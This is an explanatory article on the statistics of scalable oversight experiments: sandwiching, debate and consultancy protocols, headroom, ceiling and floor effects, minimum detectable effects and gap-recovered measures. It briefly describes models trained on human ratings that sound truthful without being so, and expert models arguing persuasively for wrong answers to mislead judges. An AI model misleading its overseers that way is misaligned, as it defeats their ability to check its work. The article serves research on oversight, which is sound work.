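# Baseline accuracy, ceiling effects and task headroom in oversight experiments

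## What an oversight experiment compares

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than whoever checks their work. The problem arises because developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the highly rated kind more common. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that where raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training will produce models that sound truthful but may not be.

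Researchers have proposed several remedies. One of the best known is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Such remedies are hard to test directly because they are meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. Experimenters therefore imitate the problem on a small scale. They take questions with known answers and find or create a judge, a person or weaker model that must decide whether an answer is right but cannot do so reliably alone. The judge then gets help from an expert, a stronger model or better-informed person, through a fixed procedure called a protocol. Because the experimenters have the answer key, they can count how often the judge decides correctly with that help.

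### The sandwiching design

The usual template for these imitations comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), which Ajeya Cotra wrote while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of writing about illness and could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued a prompt as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who understood less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know that they had succeeded.

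Cotra suggested "sandwiching" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the chosen task and one more capable, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In one example, people fluent in English and French train a translation model, and the researchers then try to match the result using people who speak only one of the languages and have, at most, a dictionary for the other. Cotra's other examples were coding puzzles overseen by people who cannot code, and long economics or physics questions overseen by people who know very little about the subject.

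Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out an explicit design with three parties. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some skill or knowledge that it requires. The model has most of that skill or knowledge but does not reliably provide it. The specialists can do the task properly, and their evaluation sets the upper bound on how good the supervision could be. The non-experts cannot consult specialists, or read what they have already written, until the result is ready to be marked.

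Work then proceeds in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model, or how they use it, until they are convinced that it performs well. The specialists then check whether the non-experts were right. The outer loop repeats this process with revised oversight techniques. The hope is to find a technique that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, without outside correction, because nobody will be able to provide that correction once models surpass the specialists too. Cotra argues in an appendix that if a technique has worked in several domains, and for people at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason for it to fail just as the model passes the best human. This is an extrapolation, and Cotra reports being very unsure about what work beyond sandwiching would look like.

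Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways for their own trial. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and a fixed answer key replaced the specialists. People chatting with the 2022 model answered questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Later debate experiments kept the answer key, which makes them much cheaper to run. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that without specialists it is harder to measure the best performance anyone could have got out of the model.

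The word "expert" has also changed meaning. For Bowman and colleagues, the experts do the marking. In debate experiments, the expert is the supervised party, whose arguments the judge has to weigh, so the people at the top of Cotra's sandwich are better called specialists.

### One question under four conditions

Suppose a science-fiction story ends with a pilot turning back before reaching the moon, and a judge who has not read the story is asked why. Option A is that the fuel was low, and option B is that the pilot recognised the voice on the radio. According to the story, B is correct. A test would contain, say, 200 such questions, each about a different story.

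**The judge alone** sees the question and the two options. Low fuel is the more ordinary reason for turning back, so a sensible judge may well choose A and be wrong. On other questions, common sense will lead to the right answer. The unassisted accuracy is the share of questions the judge gets right without the expert's help, and here it might be 55%. Michael and colleagues used roughly this kind of question and asked their judges for probabilities before any argument began. In 91% of debates, the judge gave each option a probability between 45% and 55%.

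In **consultancy**, one expert, the consultant, has read the story and argues for an answer the experimenters assign, which is wrong half the time. A consultant assigned answer A will quote the passage in which the pilot glances at the fuel gauge and leave out the radio. The judge can ask questions before choosing an answer. If the judge is correct 85% of the time when the consultant argues for the right answer and 55% of the time when the consultant argues for the wrong one, overall accuracy is 70%. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. Michael and colleagues introduced this protocol as a baseline for debate. They meant it to imitate a worst case of training on human ratings, and they made half the assigned answers wrong so that the judge would start from the same odds as in a debate.

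In open consultancy, the expert, or consultant, argues for the answer it would itself choose. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included this variant because it is closer to how people would use such a system. The variant also changes what a judge's score means. The consultant, a Google model of that year, chose correctly on 88% of the questions about a text that the judge could not see, so a judge who always agreed with it would also have scored 88%.

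**In debate**, both experts have read the story, and each argues for one of the two answers. The expert arguing for B can now quote the radio passage and add that the fuel gauge stood at half. The judge still has not read the story but has seen the evidence each side thought most useful, and might reach 80% accuracy.

**With full information**, the judge gets the story itself and enough time to read it. Accuracy might be 92%, and would probably not reach 100% because people misread and some reference answers are wrong or arguable.

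| Condition | What the judge has | Accuracy (invented) | Distance to the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Question and options | 55% | 37 points |
| Consultancy | One expert, wrong half the time | 70% | 22 points |
| Debate | Two opposed experts | 80% | 12 points |
| Full information | The story | 92% | – |

The last row gives the upper bound, the best accuracy attainable on the task. Either of the first two rows can serve as the baseline for debate, depending on the question. Debate gains 25 points over the judge alone, which shows that the help was useful. Its 10-point gain over consultancy is some evidence of the value of adding an opponent. Headroom is the upper bound minus the accuracy of the comparison condition, so it is 37 points when debate is compared with the judge alone and 22 when it is compared with consultancy, even though the questions and the judge are the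 same.

Chance level is the accuracy of pure guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. A judge who scores just above chance knows very few of the answers. If the judge in the example either knows an answer or flips a coin, then 55% accuracy means knowing one answer in ten, and 45 of every 55 correct answers are luck. A floor effect is the loss of measurable differences because scores are close to chance. If the experts argued so obscurely that the judge scored 52% after consultancy and 53% after debate, the test would barely distinguish the two protocols, even though one might be much better for a judge who could follow the arguments.

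A ceiling effect is the same loss at the other end of the scale, where scores are already close to the upper bound. Suppose the wrong options were so implausible that the judge alone scored 90%. A protocol that corrected every correctable mistake would then add two points, or four questions out of 200.

Real experiments have this structure, though some leave out a condition. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran all four conditions with language models as judges. Accuracy was 48% for the judge alone, 54% with consultancy, 76% with debate and 92.5% with the full text. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88% in the first three conditions, but were not tested with the full text. For that condition, the study used a figure of 89% from the creators of the question set. Taken at face value, this puts debate one point below perfect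 oversight. But Khan and colleagues had kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, so they regard 89% as a lower bound on what informed people would score. The headroom above debate for human judges is therefore uncertain.

Experimenters can't always measure the upper bound by giving the judge more information. Kenton and colleagues could give their judges the full text only on tasks that had one. On a mathematics or logic problem, the judge already sees everything the expert sees, so the upper bound has to come from another source. Experimenters can use published scores for specialists, as Bowman and colleagues did, or assume that every answer in the key is correct.

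### The headroom criterion

Headroom became an explicit requirement soon after Cotra's proposal. In August 2021 Daniel Ziegler published a short forum post, *Some criteria for sandwiching projects*, which lists four things that a project needs:

- an aligned metric, meaning some trustworthy way of telling whether the answers are good, from specialists or another source of truth;
- a model that can do better on the task than the labellers who provide its training data;
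- headroom on that metric, so that baseline methods fall well short of the best possible performance;
- a natural plan of attack, meaning a simple approach that the researchers expect to work.

For the third item, Ziegler wants the baseline to fall short mainly because the model is pursuing the wrong objective, and not merely because it is incapable. Suppose a model trained on labellers' ratings answers 70% of questions correctly. If the same model reaches 90% when trained on the true answers, it already had the ability, and 20 points were lost because the labellers rewarded the wrong things. Better oversight could in principle recover them. If it reaches only 72%, nearly all the remaining errors are on questions the model cannot do, and even perfect oversight would add about two points. From the 70% baseline alone, both tasks appear to have 30 points of room for improvement. Ziegler suggests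 training on the trusted metric to check what the model can do, but notes that this could be expensive.

Bowman and colleagues make the same distinction in their definitions. A model is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a moderate amount of training on good examples, makes it perform well. A capable model is misaligned if it still performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task.

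Ziegler's condition has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, a bigger model scores better on the metric, but a model of the same size would do much better with a better objective. In the stronger version, bigger models do no better, or stay far below the best possible performance however large they become. Ziegler accepts the weaker version but prefers the stronger one because it probably indicates a larger alignment gap and looks more like the future problem. For a debate experiment that trains no models and scores only the judge, the rough equivalent is that the judge's errors should come from failing to recognise the better argument. If neither expert understands the question, there may be no better argument to recognise.

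Ziegler then graded an example project against the list. In this project, a model answers questions about documents that nearly fill its context window, while each labeller sees only snippets of about 200 tokens (somewhat fewer than 200 words). The plan was to train one model to check whether a snippet supports an answer, a second to search the whole document for the most convincing snippet, and a third to choose the answer with the best support. Ziegler gave the project 5 out of 5 for its metric, because people who read the whole document can mark the answers, and 4 for the plan. Headroom got only 2, because an ordinary language model with no special training might already do about as well as a model with a better objective. Using a larger model would also be one of the surest ways to improve the score, so the project could meet only the weaker version of the headroom condition.

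The model's superiority over the labellers was graded 3, and the reasoning behind that grade shows how narrow the usable range of question difficulty can be. Oversight is too easy when a single passage settles the question, but the models of 2021 might have failed the more interesting questions that require several passages. The labellers were worse than the model only because the design kept most of the document from them. Ziegler expected to learn something from such restrictions, but thought they weaken the analogy with supervising a superhuman system.

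Cotra had wanted "fuzzy" tasks such as giving advice, for which no simple training signal exists. Rohin Shah, summarising Ziegler's post in the Alignment Newsletter, observed that the criteria put less emphasis on such tasks, where a trustworthy metric is hard to find. Kenton and colleagues objected to the reading-comprehension experiments because superhuman systems will probably differ from people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to a text, so the gap between judge and expert should not come from a hidden text alone. In the imaginary test above, hiding the story from the judge creates 37 points of headroom, but showing it to the judge would close most of that gap without any debate. No such document exists for a judge who can see a whole proof but cannot follow it.

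## How starting accuracy limits the improvement a study can detect

Headroom limits the gain a protocol can produce. A study may still miss a gain within that limit, because accuracy measured on 100 judgments would differ by a few points on another 100. Careful planners therefore calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains this calculation for language-model testing and suggests using it to decide whether a test is worth running.

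### The smallest detectable gain

In the simplest design, one group makes n judgments without help, another makes n judgments after debates, and no question or judge appears twice. If the true accuracy is p₁ without help, a single judgment (1 if right, 0 if wrong) has variance p₁(1 − p₁), and the average of n judgments has variance p₁(1 − p₁)/n. The same formula applies to the debate group, with true accuracy p₂. Because the groups are independent, the variance of the difference between their averages is the sum of the two variances. The standard error of the difference, roughly its typical distance from the true difference, is therefore √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n).

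By convention, experimenters accept a difference as real when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, a threshold that pure noise crosses 5% of the time. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would cross it in only half of all studies, because the measured value lands below the true one as often as above it. To raise that chance to 80%, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. The sum is 2.8:

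minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

Since p₂ is p₁ plus the effect, the effect appears on both sides, and the easiest way to solve the equation is to try values until the sides agree. With 100 judgments per group, this gives:

| Unassisted accuracy | Smallest detectable gain | Share of headroom if the upper bound is 100% | Share of headroom if the upper bound is 92.5% |
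|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 points | 38% | 45% |
| 75% | 15 points | 59% | 85% |
| 90% | 9 points | 89% | Undetectable: only 2.5 points exist |

As starting accuracy rises, the study can detect a smaller gain in percentage points, but that gain is a much larger share of the remaining errors. If starting accuracy is 50%, the study would probably detect the improvement from a protocol that removes two in five errors. If it is 90%, the protocol would have to remove nearly all of them.

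The last column uses as its upper bound the accuracy that language-model judges reached with the full text in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. A protocol that raised judges from 90% to that bound would add 2.5 points, and a study would need about 2,000 judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. With only 100 judgments per group and an unassisted accuracy above about 79%, even a protocol that helped judges as much as giving them the full text would have less than an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

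As starting accuracy rises from 50%, headroom shrinks faster than noise, so the lower variance near the top doesn't make up for the lost headroom. Between 50% and 90%, the headroom below 100% falls by four fifths, while the standard deviation of a single judgment falls by only two fifths, from 0.5 to 0.3. If a protocol always halves the judge's errors, detecting the improvement takes about 55 judgments per group from a start of 50%, about 150 from 75% and about 430 from 90%. The problem is worse when the upper bound on accuracy is below 100%. A judge who has reached a bound of 92.5%, for example, has no room to improve, but the judgments still vary because 7.5% of them are wrong.

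The formula also becomes unreliable near 100%. It assumes that measured accuracies follow a bell curve around the true value, an assumption based on the central limit theorem (CLT). But a judge with a true accuracy of 99% makes an average of one error per 100 judgments and often makes none. The usual estimate of the standard error is then zero, as though the accuracy were known exactly. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval extends past 100% whenever the score is above about 96%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations across all levels of true accuracy, in which these intervals missed the true value 7.5% of the time with 100 questions, instead of the intended 5%.

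They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For 100 correct answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 96% to 100%, which is far more believable than an interval of no width. The 9-point figure in the table is therefore only a rough guide. When planning a study in that range, it would be better to simulate it many times and count how often the chosen test detects the improvement.

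*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is one of the few debate studies to report a minimum detectable effect. In its version of debate, one model writes and defends a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight however many there are of each. On two of the five model pairings, debate showed no significant advantage over open consultancy. The minimum detectable effects for those pairings were about 3.3 and 4.6 points, so the researchers interpreted the results as ruling out gains larger than about 3 to 5 points, not as proof that debate had no effect.

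In the same study, debate beat open consultancy by 14.0 points on 976 programming problems when the judge was the model Qwen3.5-35B. Elasky and colleagues then gave the same transcripts to a larger judge from the same family. The consultancy baseline rose from 69 to 81, the debate score stayed at about 83 or 84, and debate's advantage shrank to 3.3 points. That advantage was still significant with 976 problems, but scaling the margin of error to 100 problems gives a minimum detectable effect of about 11 points. A study of that size would very probably have reported that debate made no difference.

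### Guessing at the bottom of the scale

As the table shows, experimenters get the most headroom by starting judges as close to chance as they can, but a judge's score does not change when help replaces a lucky guess with real understanding.

The earlier model, in which a judge either knows an answer or guesses, gives the exact size of this loss. If the judge understands a share k of the questions and each has m options, accuracy is k + (1 − k)/m. Understanding one more question raises accuracy on that question from 1/m to 1, so the average gain is half a correct answer with two options and three quarters of one with four. Solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing, k = (mp − 1)/(m − 1), where p is the measured accuracy.

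Suppose debate raises the share of questions a judge understands from 10% to 30%, and the judge guesses on the rest. With two options, accuracy rises from 55% to 65%, and detecting the change takes about 370 judgments per group. With four options, accuracy rises from 32.5% to 47.5%, and detecting the change takes about 160. Adding options therefore makes the test more sensitive, but extra options fit awkwardly with a debate between two experts. Khan and colleagues gave their judges only the correct answer and the best wrong one, which keeps the debate simple but makes the test noisier.

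The model is crude because real judges often partly know an answer, and a well-written wrong option attracts people who would do better by guessing at random. The language-model judges in that experiment scored 48% without help, so the formula puts their understanding at minus 4%. A figure like that is a sign that the score is at chance or that the wrong options are attracting judges, not a literal measure of understanding.

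When accuracy starts near chance, a study can miss harm as well as help. A judge who understands one question in ten and guesses on the rest would score 55% on a two-option test. If a confusing protocol made the judge forget everything, accuracy would fall only to 50%, and a study would need nearly 1,600 judgments per group to detect the drop. Accuracy can fall far below 50%, however, if an expert misleads the judge by arguing successfully for wrong answers.

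In consultancy, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50% overall, the same as one who ignores the consultant and flips a coin. When Khan and colleagues fitted a line relating the consultant's success at persuasion to judge accuracy, they fixed its end at 50% accuracy for a consultant who always persuades the judge. Splitting the results by whether the consultant was right distinguishes the gullible judge from the coin-flipper, because the gullible judge scores 100% when the consultant is right and 0% when the consultant is wrong, while the coin-flipper scores 50% in both cases.

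### Using the same questions twice

So far, the two groups have answered different questions, and some of the noise comes from one group drawing harder ones. If both conditions use the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels when the experimenter subtracts one from the other.

The smallest gain this paired design can detect depends on how often the two conditions disagree. Let b be the share of questions that only the assisted judge gets right, and c the share that only the unassisted judge gets right. The gain is b − c, and its variance per question is b + c − (b − c)². Starting from 75% with 100 questions, the smallest detectable gain was 15 points with independent groups. With pairing, it is about 11 points if debate turns 3% of otherwise correct answers wrong, and about 7 if it never does. In the latter case, detecting a move from 90% to 92.5%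 would need only about 300 questions, each judged twice, instead of 2,000 judgments per group. However, only seven or eight of those questions would change from wrong to right, so the result would depend heavily on whether the answer key is correct for each of them.

Miller gives a general formula for paired comparisons that separates two kinds of noise. Questions differ in how much a method helps on them, and a model may also answer the same question differently on two tries. Repeating each question K times and averaging divides the second kind of noise by K and leaves the first untouched:

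n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between conditions A and B, and the σ² terms are the variances from repeated answers. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when there is no noise from repeated answers. Miller uses 1/9 for ω², but the example's assumptions (scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, so the correct number is about 727. Collecting more answers per question still helps after this correction. With 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points by Miller's figures, or from 12.8 to 6.8 with the corrected variance.

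Miller advises against lowering a model's sampling temperature as a shortcut to reducing noise. A lower temperature makes the model's answers more predictable, but it may turn noise that averaging repeated answers would have removed into differences between questions, which this averaging cannot remove. In one constructed example, lowering the temperature triples the variance that remains after averaging.

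Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the noise from repeated answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach significance without pairing or averaging, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both. The minimum effect detectable at 80% power is about 1.4 times these significance thresholds. Wang studied models answering questions rather than judges reading debates, so an oversight study would need its own estimates.

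Pairing is only partly possible with human judges. As Wang points out, people cannot forget what they first thought, and someone who has read a debate about a story can no longer judge it unassisted. Khan and colleagues let each story appear only once in their human experiments. The usual compromise is to give the same question to different people in different conditions, which controls for the difficulty of the question but not for differences in skill between judges.

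### When 100 judgments are worth fewer than 100

Experimenters with a limited budget often collect 100 judgments by asking ten people ten questions each, or by writing five questions about each of 20 stories. These judgments are not independent, because a careful judge is careful on all ten questions and a confusing story affects all five questions about it. Each further judgment from the same source therefore adds less information than the first.

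The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, measures how much information is lost when several judgments come from the same source, such as a judge. Here m is the number of judgments per source and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between sources. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgments. If ten judges answer ten questions each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, so the 100 judgments are as informative as about 69 independent ones. The smallest detectable gain from a starting accuracy of 75% then rises from 15 to 17 percentage points.

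That calculation applies when each judge works in only one condition. If every judge answers half their questions with debate and half without, a skilful judge raises both averages, so the difference between them is largely unaffected. One of the easiest ways to get a false result is for the debate group to contain better judges by chance, and this design prevents that without requiring anything extra.

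Scores can be much less precise when questions share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance, so extra variants added little information. In a reading test with more than 9,600 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error.

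A study with very few sources cannot reliably estimate ρ from its own data. Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from two software repositories and computed intervals by resampling whole repositories, a standard remedy. The intervals should have contained the true score in 95% of draws but did so in only 53%, and in none when the tasks came from a single repository. The suggested fix is to estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier results on the same test. For a debate experiment with three or four judges, this means estimating the variation between judges from other data, because so few people reveal very little about how much judges in general differ.

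Published error bars often leave these things out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Solomon Messing that typical pipelines for evaluating language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true minimum detectable effects are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported errors imply. Tools for calculating better error bars already exist. For example, the Python library *evalci* (2026) applies paired and clustered comparisons to the output of common testing software. According to its introduction, all of its methods are decades old.

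### Points, odds and gap recovered

Suppose a study has enough judgments to measure gains well, and debate raises accuracy from 60% to 75% on one set of two-option questions and from 85% to 94% on another. On which set did debate help more?

| Measure | 60% to 75% | 85% to 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 15 | 9 |
| Odds ratio | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Gap recovered, with an upper bound of 100% | 38% | 60% |
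| Odds ratio after correcting for guessing | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers per wrong one, and the odds ratio compares the odds with and without help. Help raises the odds from 1.5 to 3 in the first set and from 5.7 to 15.7 in the second. The first set gains more percentage points, but the second has the larger odds ratio (about 2.8, compared with 2) because help removes 9 of its 15 errors per 100 questions, compared with 15 of 40 in the first set. Correcting for guessing reverses the order again. The share of questions the judge understands rises from 20% to 50% in the first set and from 70% to 88% in the second, which gives the first set the larger odds ratio (4, compared with about 3.1).

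All of these measures are valid. Points count the additional correct decisions per 100 questions, which is what a user would notice. Odds ratios are useful when one expects a method to multiply the odds of a correct decision by a similar factor at every level of difficulty, but they do not restore the sensitivity lost when starting accuracy is high. Detecting an odds ratio of 2 takes about 130 judgments per group when starting accuracy is 50% and about 490 when it is 90%. Bowyer and colleagues warn that the ordinary bell-curve interval does not apply to odds ratios, and they give a short Bayesian calculation that works for both points and odds ratios.

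Gap recovered is the assisted gain (A − U) divided by the largest possible gain (B − U), where U is the judge's accuracy without help, A is the accuracy with help and B is the upper bound. A value of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the judge has reached the bound. Correcting for guessing does not change the ratio, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

The measure, called "performance gap recovered", comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study of a related question. They trained a small model on correct answers, then used its imperfect labels to train a much larger model. They also trained a second copy of the larger model on correct answers to measure what it could do. The performance gap is the difference between the small model and this second copy, and the measure is the share of that gap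 the large model closed when it learned only from the small model's labels. When GPT-4 learned from a model of about GPT-2's level, the share was typically around half on language tasks. It was usually about 10% on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

Burns and colleagues noted that their set-up resembles sandwiching and suggested that researchers could use the set-up to compare oversight methods. When the measure is applied to debate, its top end, B, changes from what the stronger model can do to the judge's own upper bound, which experimenters often have to estimate.

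The estimate of the upper bound can decide the result. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of both language-model and human judges by 28 points. The models started at 48% and had a measured upper bound of 92.5%, so they recovered 63% of the gap between the two. The humans started at 60%, and their bound of 89% was taken from elsewhere, so they recovered 97% of their gap. If informed readers would have scored 95%, the human judges recovered 80%, and if informed readers would have scored 100%, the judges recovered 70%.

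A small gap also makes the fraction recovered unstable. A one-point error in the assisted accuracy shifts this fraction by one divided by the gap in points, which is 3 percentage points when the gap is 32.5 points wide and 22 when it is 4.5. An error in the unassisted accuracy changes both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose two experiments have an upper bound of 92.5% and each truly recovers half the gap, but judges start from 60% in one and 88% in the other. If the measured starting accuracy is two points too high or too low, the first result moves to 47% or 53%, and the second to 10% or 65%. If the measured starting accuracy in the second experiment were 93%, above the upper bound, the formula would turn an apparent loss into a recovery of 550%.

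Burns and colleagues reported the median share of the gap recovered over 22 language tasks, which limits the influence of any task with a tiny gap. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) used plain accuracy in the main text and reported gap recovered only in an appendix, saying that its variation across weak models gave no meaningful insight. Researchers still use gap recovered as a headline measure. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in a weak-to-strong task after seven days, and that a group of AI agents had reached 97% after five more days. A 97% recovery is impressive if the gap was 30 points but could be mostly noise if it was 3, so reports of such figures should include the underlying accuracies and their standard errors.

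### Does a method help more on hard questions?

Experimenters often want to claim that debate is especially useful on hard questions, not just useful on average, but whether the claim holds can depend on how they measure improvement. In the example above, if the 60% set is the hard one, debate helped more on hard questions when measured in percentage points and more on easy questions when measured in odds.

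The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus described this problem in memory experiments in *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978). Psychologists would find that a treatment improved recall by more items in one group than in another and conclude that it had a stronger effect on that group's memory. But the number of items recalled may not be proportional to the strength of the memory. The same increase in strength might raise recall a lot in the middle of the range and only a little near the top. Unless researchers know how the two are related, a difference between gains may come entirely from the scale, and rescaling the scores without changing their order could remove or reverse it.

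The same reasoning applies to a judge's understanding. Accuracies of 60, 75, 85 and 94% keep their order on any sensible scale, but the distances between them depend on the scale. Because the ranges from 60 to 75% and from 85 to 94% do not overlap, either can be the longer one.

Some patterns hold on any scale that preserves the order of accuracy scores. If debate helped on hard questions and did harm on easy ones, no such rescaling could turn the harm into help. The comparison also holds when the range covered by one gain contains the range covered by the other. If accuracy rose from 60% to 94% on hard questions and from 75% to 85% on easy ones, the gain on hard questions would be larger on every such scale.

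Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues returned to the subject in *On the Interpretation of Removable Interactions* (2012) and found that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of it. They used a citation history, a questionnaire, and a review of textbooks and one journal's articles. In their examples, from research on forgetting and ageing, researchers had treated differences on a particular scale as facts about the mind.

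The objection applies only to claims about something the score is used to infer, such as how much a judge has understood. When the score itself is what matters, there is no scale to choose. An organisation with 1,000 hard cases and 1,000 easy ones would get 150 more correct decisions from using debate on the hard cases and 90 more from using it on the easy ones, whichever scale the analysis uses. The claim that debate works better when the arguments are difficult needs more support. The pattern should at least hold in both percentage points and odds, and preferably at several starting accuracies, so that the ranges for difficult and easy arguments overlap.

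### What confidence can add

Accuracy records only which side of 50% the judge ended on. If judges state probabilities, an experimenter can also credit them for how far they moved. With two possible answers, the Brier score penalises a judge by (1 − q)², where q is the probability given to the correct answer. The logarithmic score is ln q, which is zero when the judge is certain of the correct answer and falls without limit as q approaches zero. Under both rules, judges get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

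Confidence scores such as the Brier score can change even when accuracy does not. A judge whose confidence in the correct answer rises from 70% to 95% is right both times, but the Brier penalty drops from 0.09 to 0.0025. A judge who goes from 20% to 45% is still counted as wrong, but the penalty falls from 0.64 to 0.30. Confidence scores are therefore most useful when judges are mostly right but unsure, or when a protocol moves them only part of the way toward the correct answer. If judges are already correct and 99% sure, their scores have almost no room to improve.

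Khan and colleagues collected confidence ratings from their human judges and found that the ratings matched actual accuracy better after debate than after consultancy. When they discarded judgments below a confidence threshold, debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy wherever they set the threshold. This result is more informative than a single pair of accuracies and would matter to anyone who planned to send low-confidence cases elsewhere.

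When a language-model judge answers without reasoning step by step, Miller suggests scoring the probability it gives to the correct option instead of one sampled answer. This removes the random variation between repeated answers and, in an example with question difficulty spread evenly, cuts the variance of the score by two thirds. The advantage disappears if the judge has to reason at length first, because the reasoning varies from one attempt to the next.

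A judge's confidence score can improve without the judge knowing more. For example, a cautious judge who is right 85% of the time but always claims to be 60% sure has an average Brier penalty of 0.19. If a protocol taught this judge to claim 85% instead, the penalty would fall to about 0.13 with no change in the judge's answers. Better calibration of this kind may be worth having, but an experimenter should report it separately from accuracy.

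These scores also can't correct a bad answer key. If 7.5% of the reference answers are wrong and nobody can tell which, a judge who knew every true answer and allowed for the errors would still have an average penalty of about 0.07. The logarithmic score can penalize these errors much more heavily. A judge who is 99% sure of a true answer that the key marks as wrong scores −4.6 on that question, enough to cancel many small improvements on other questions. Judgments by the same person are also still not independent when they are given as confidence scores, and may be even more dependent, since some people habitually say 95% where others say 70%.

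## How much help can show at different levels of judge and helper ability

Low unassisted accuracy leaves room for improvement but doesn't guarantee it. In the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, two weak judges both started at about 69 on macro-F1, when only one expert was defending a solution. Adding a critic raised one judge's score by 14 points and left the other's unchanged. Help can improve a judge's score only if the expert knows something the judge doesn't and the judge can use it.

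### Flat stretches at both ends

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a simple model of how oversight skill depends on general ability. They treat debate as a game that the judge wins by choosing the correct answer and the debaters win by preventing that. Each language model gets two Elo ratings on the scale used in chess, one as a judge and one as a debater. If the judge's rating is D points above the debater's, the judge should be right with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). That probability is 50% for equal ratings, 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

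The model then relates the rating in the game, E, to general ability, g:

- E = E₁ when g is below g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂

Below g₁, the player is too weak for extra ability to matter, like a toddler who loses every game of chess. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, the task is saturated, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw whatever their general ability.

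For the debate game, Engels and colleagues used 13 models from 2025 or earlier, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o. The debaters argued for three rounds over 20 questions from each of four datasets. The researchers counted how often each judge was right against each debater, then found the ratings that made those results most likely. They measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

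Finally, they fitted four shapes to the ratings: a straight line, a line with a flat stretch at the bottom, one with a flat stretch at the top, and one with both. They chose the shape with the lowest value of the Akaike information criterion, 2(k − ln L), where k is the number of free parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fit. Each flat stretch adds one parameter, so it lowers the criterion only if it raises ln L by more than 1. Choosing the straight line means only that the tested models gave too little evidence of a plateau, and stronger judges might still reach one.

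On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed level. The pattern was similar on a reading test and a logic test, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both ratings were mostly flat. These trends are rough because each dataset had 20 questions. If a judge is right 75% of the time, their measured accuracy against any one debater has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

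These ratings come only from debates, so a rising line does not show that debate helped. Stronger judges may have known more of the answers beforehand. The benefit of debate at a given ability is the difference in accuracy between judges with debate and judges alone. Suppose that accuracy rises from chance to the upper bound between abilities of 1,200 and 1,500 for judges alone, and between 1,100 and 1,400 for judges with debate. Debate would then move a judge at 1,300 from a third of the way up to two thirds. There would be no benefit for a judge at 1,050, who would guess in both conditions, or for a judge at 1,550, who would be at the upper bound in both.

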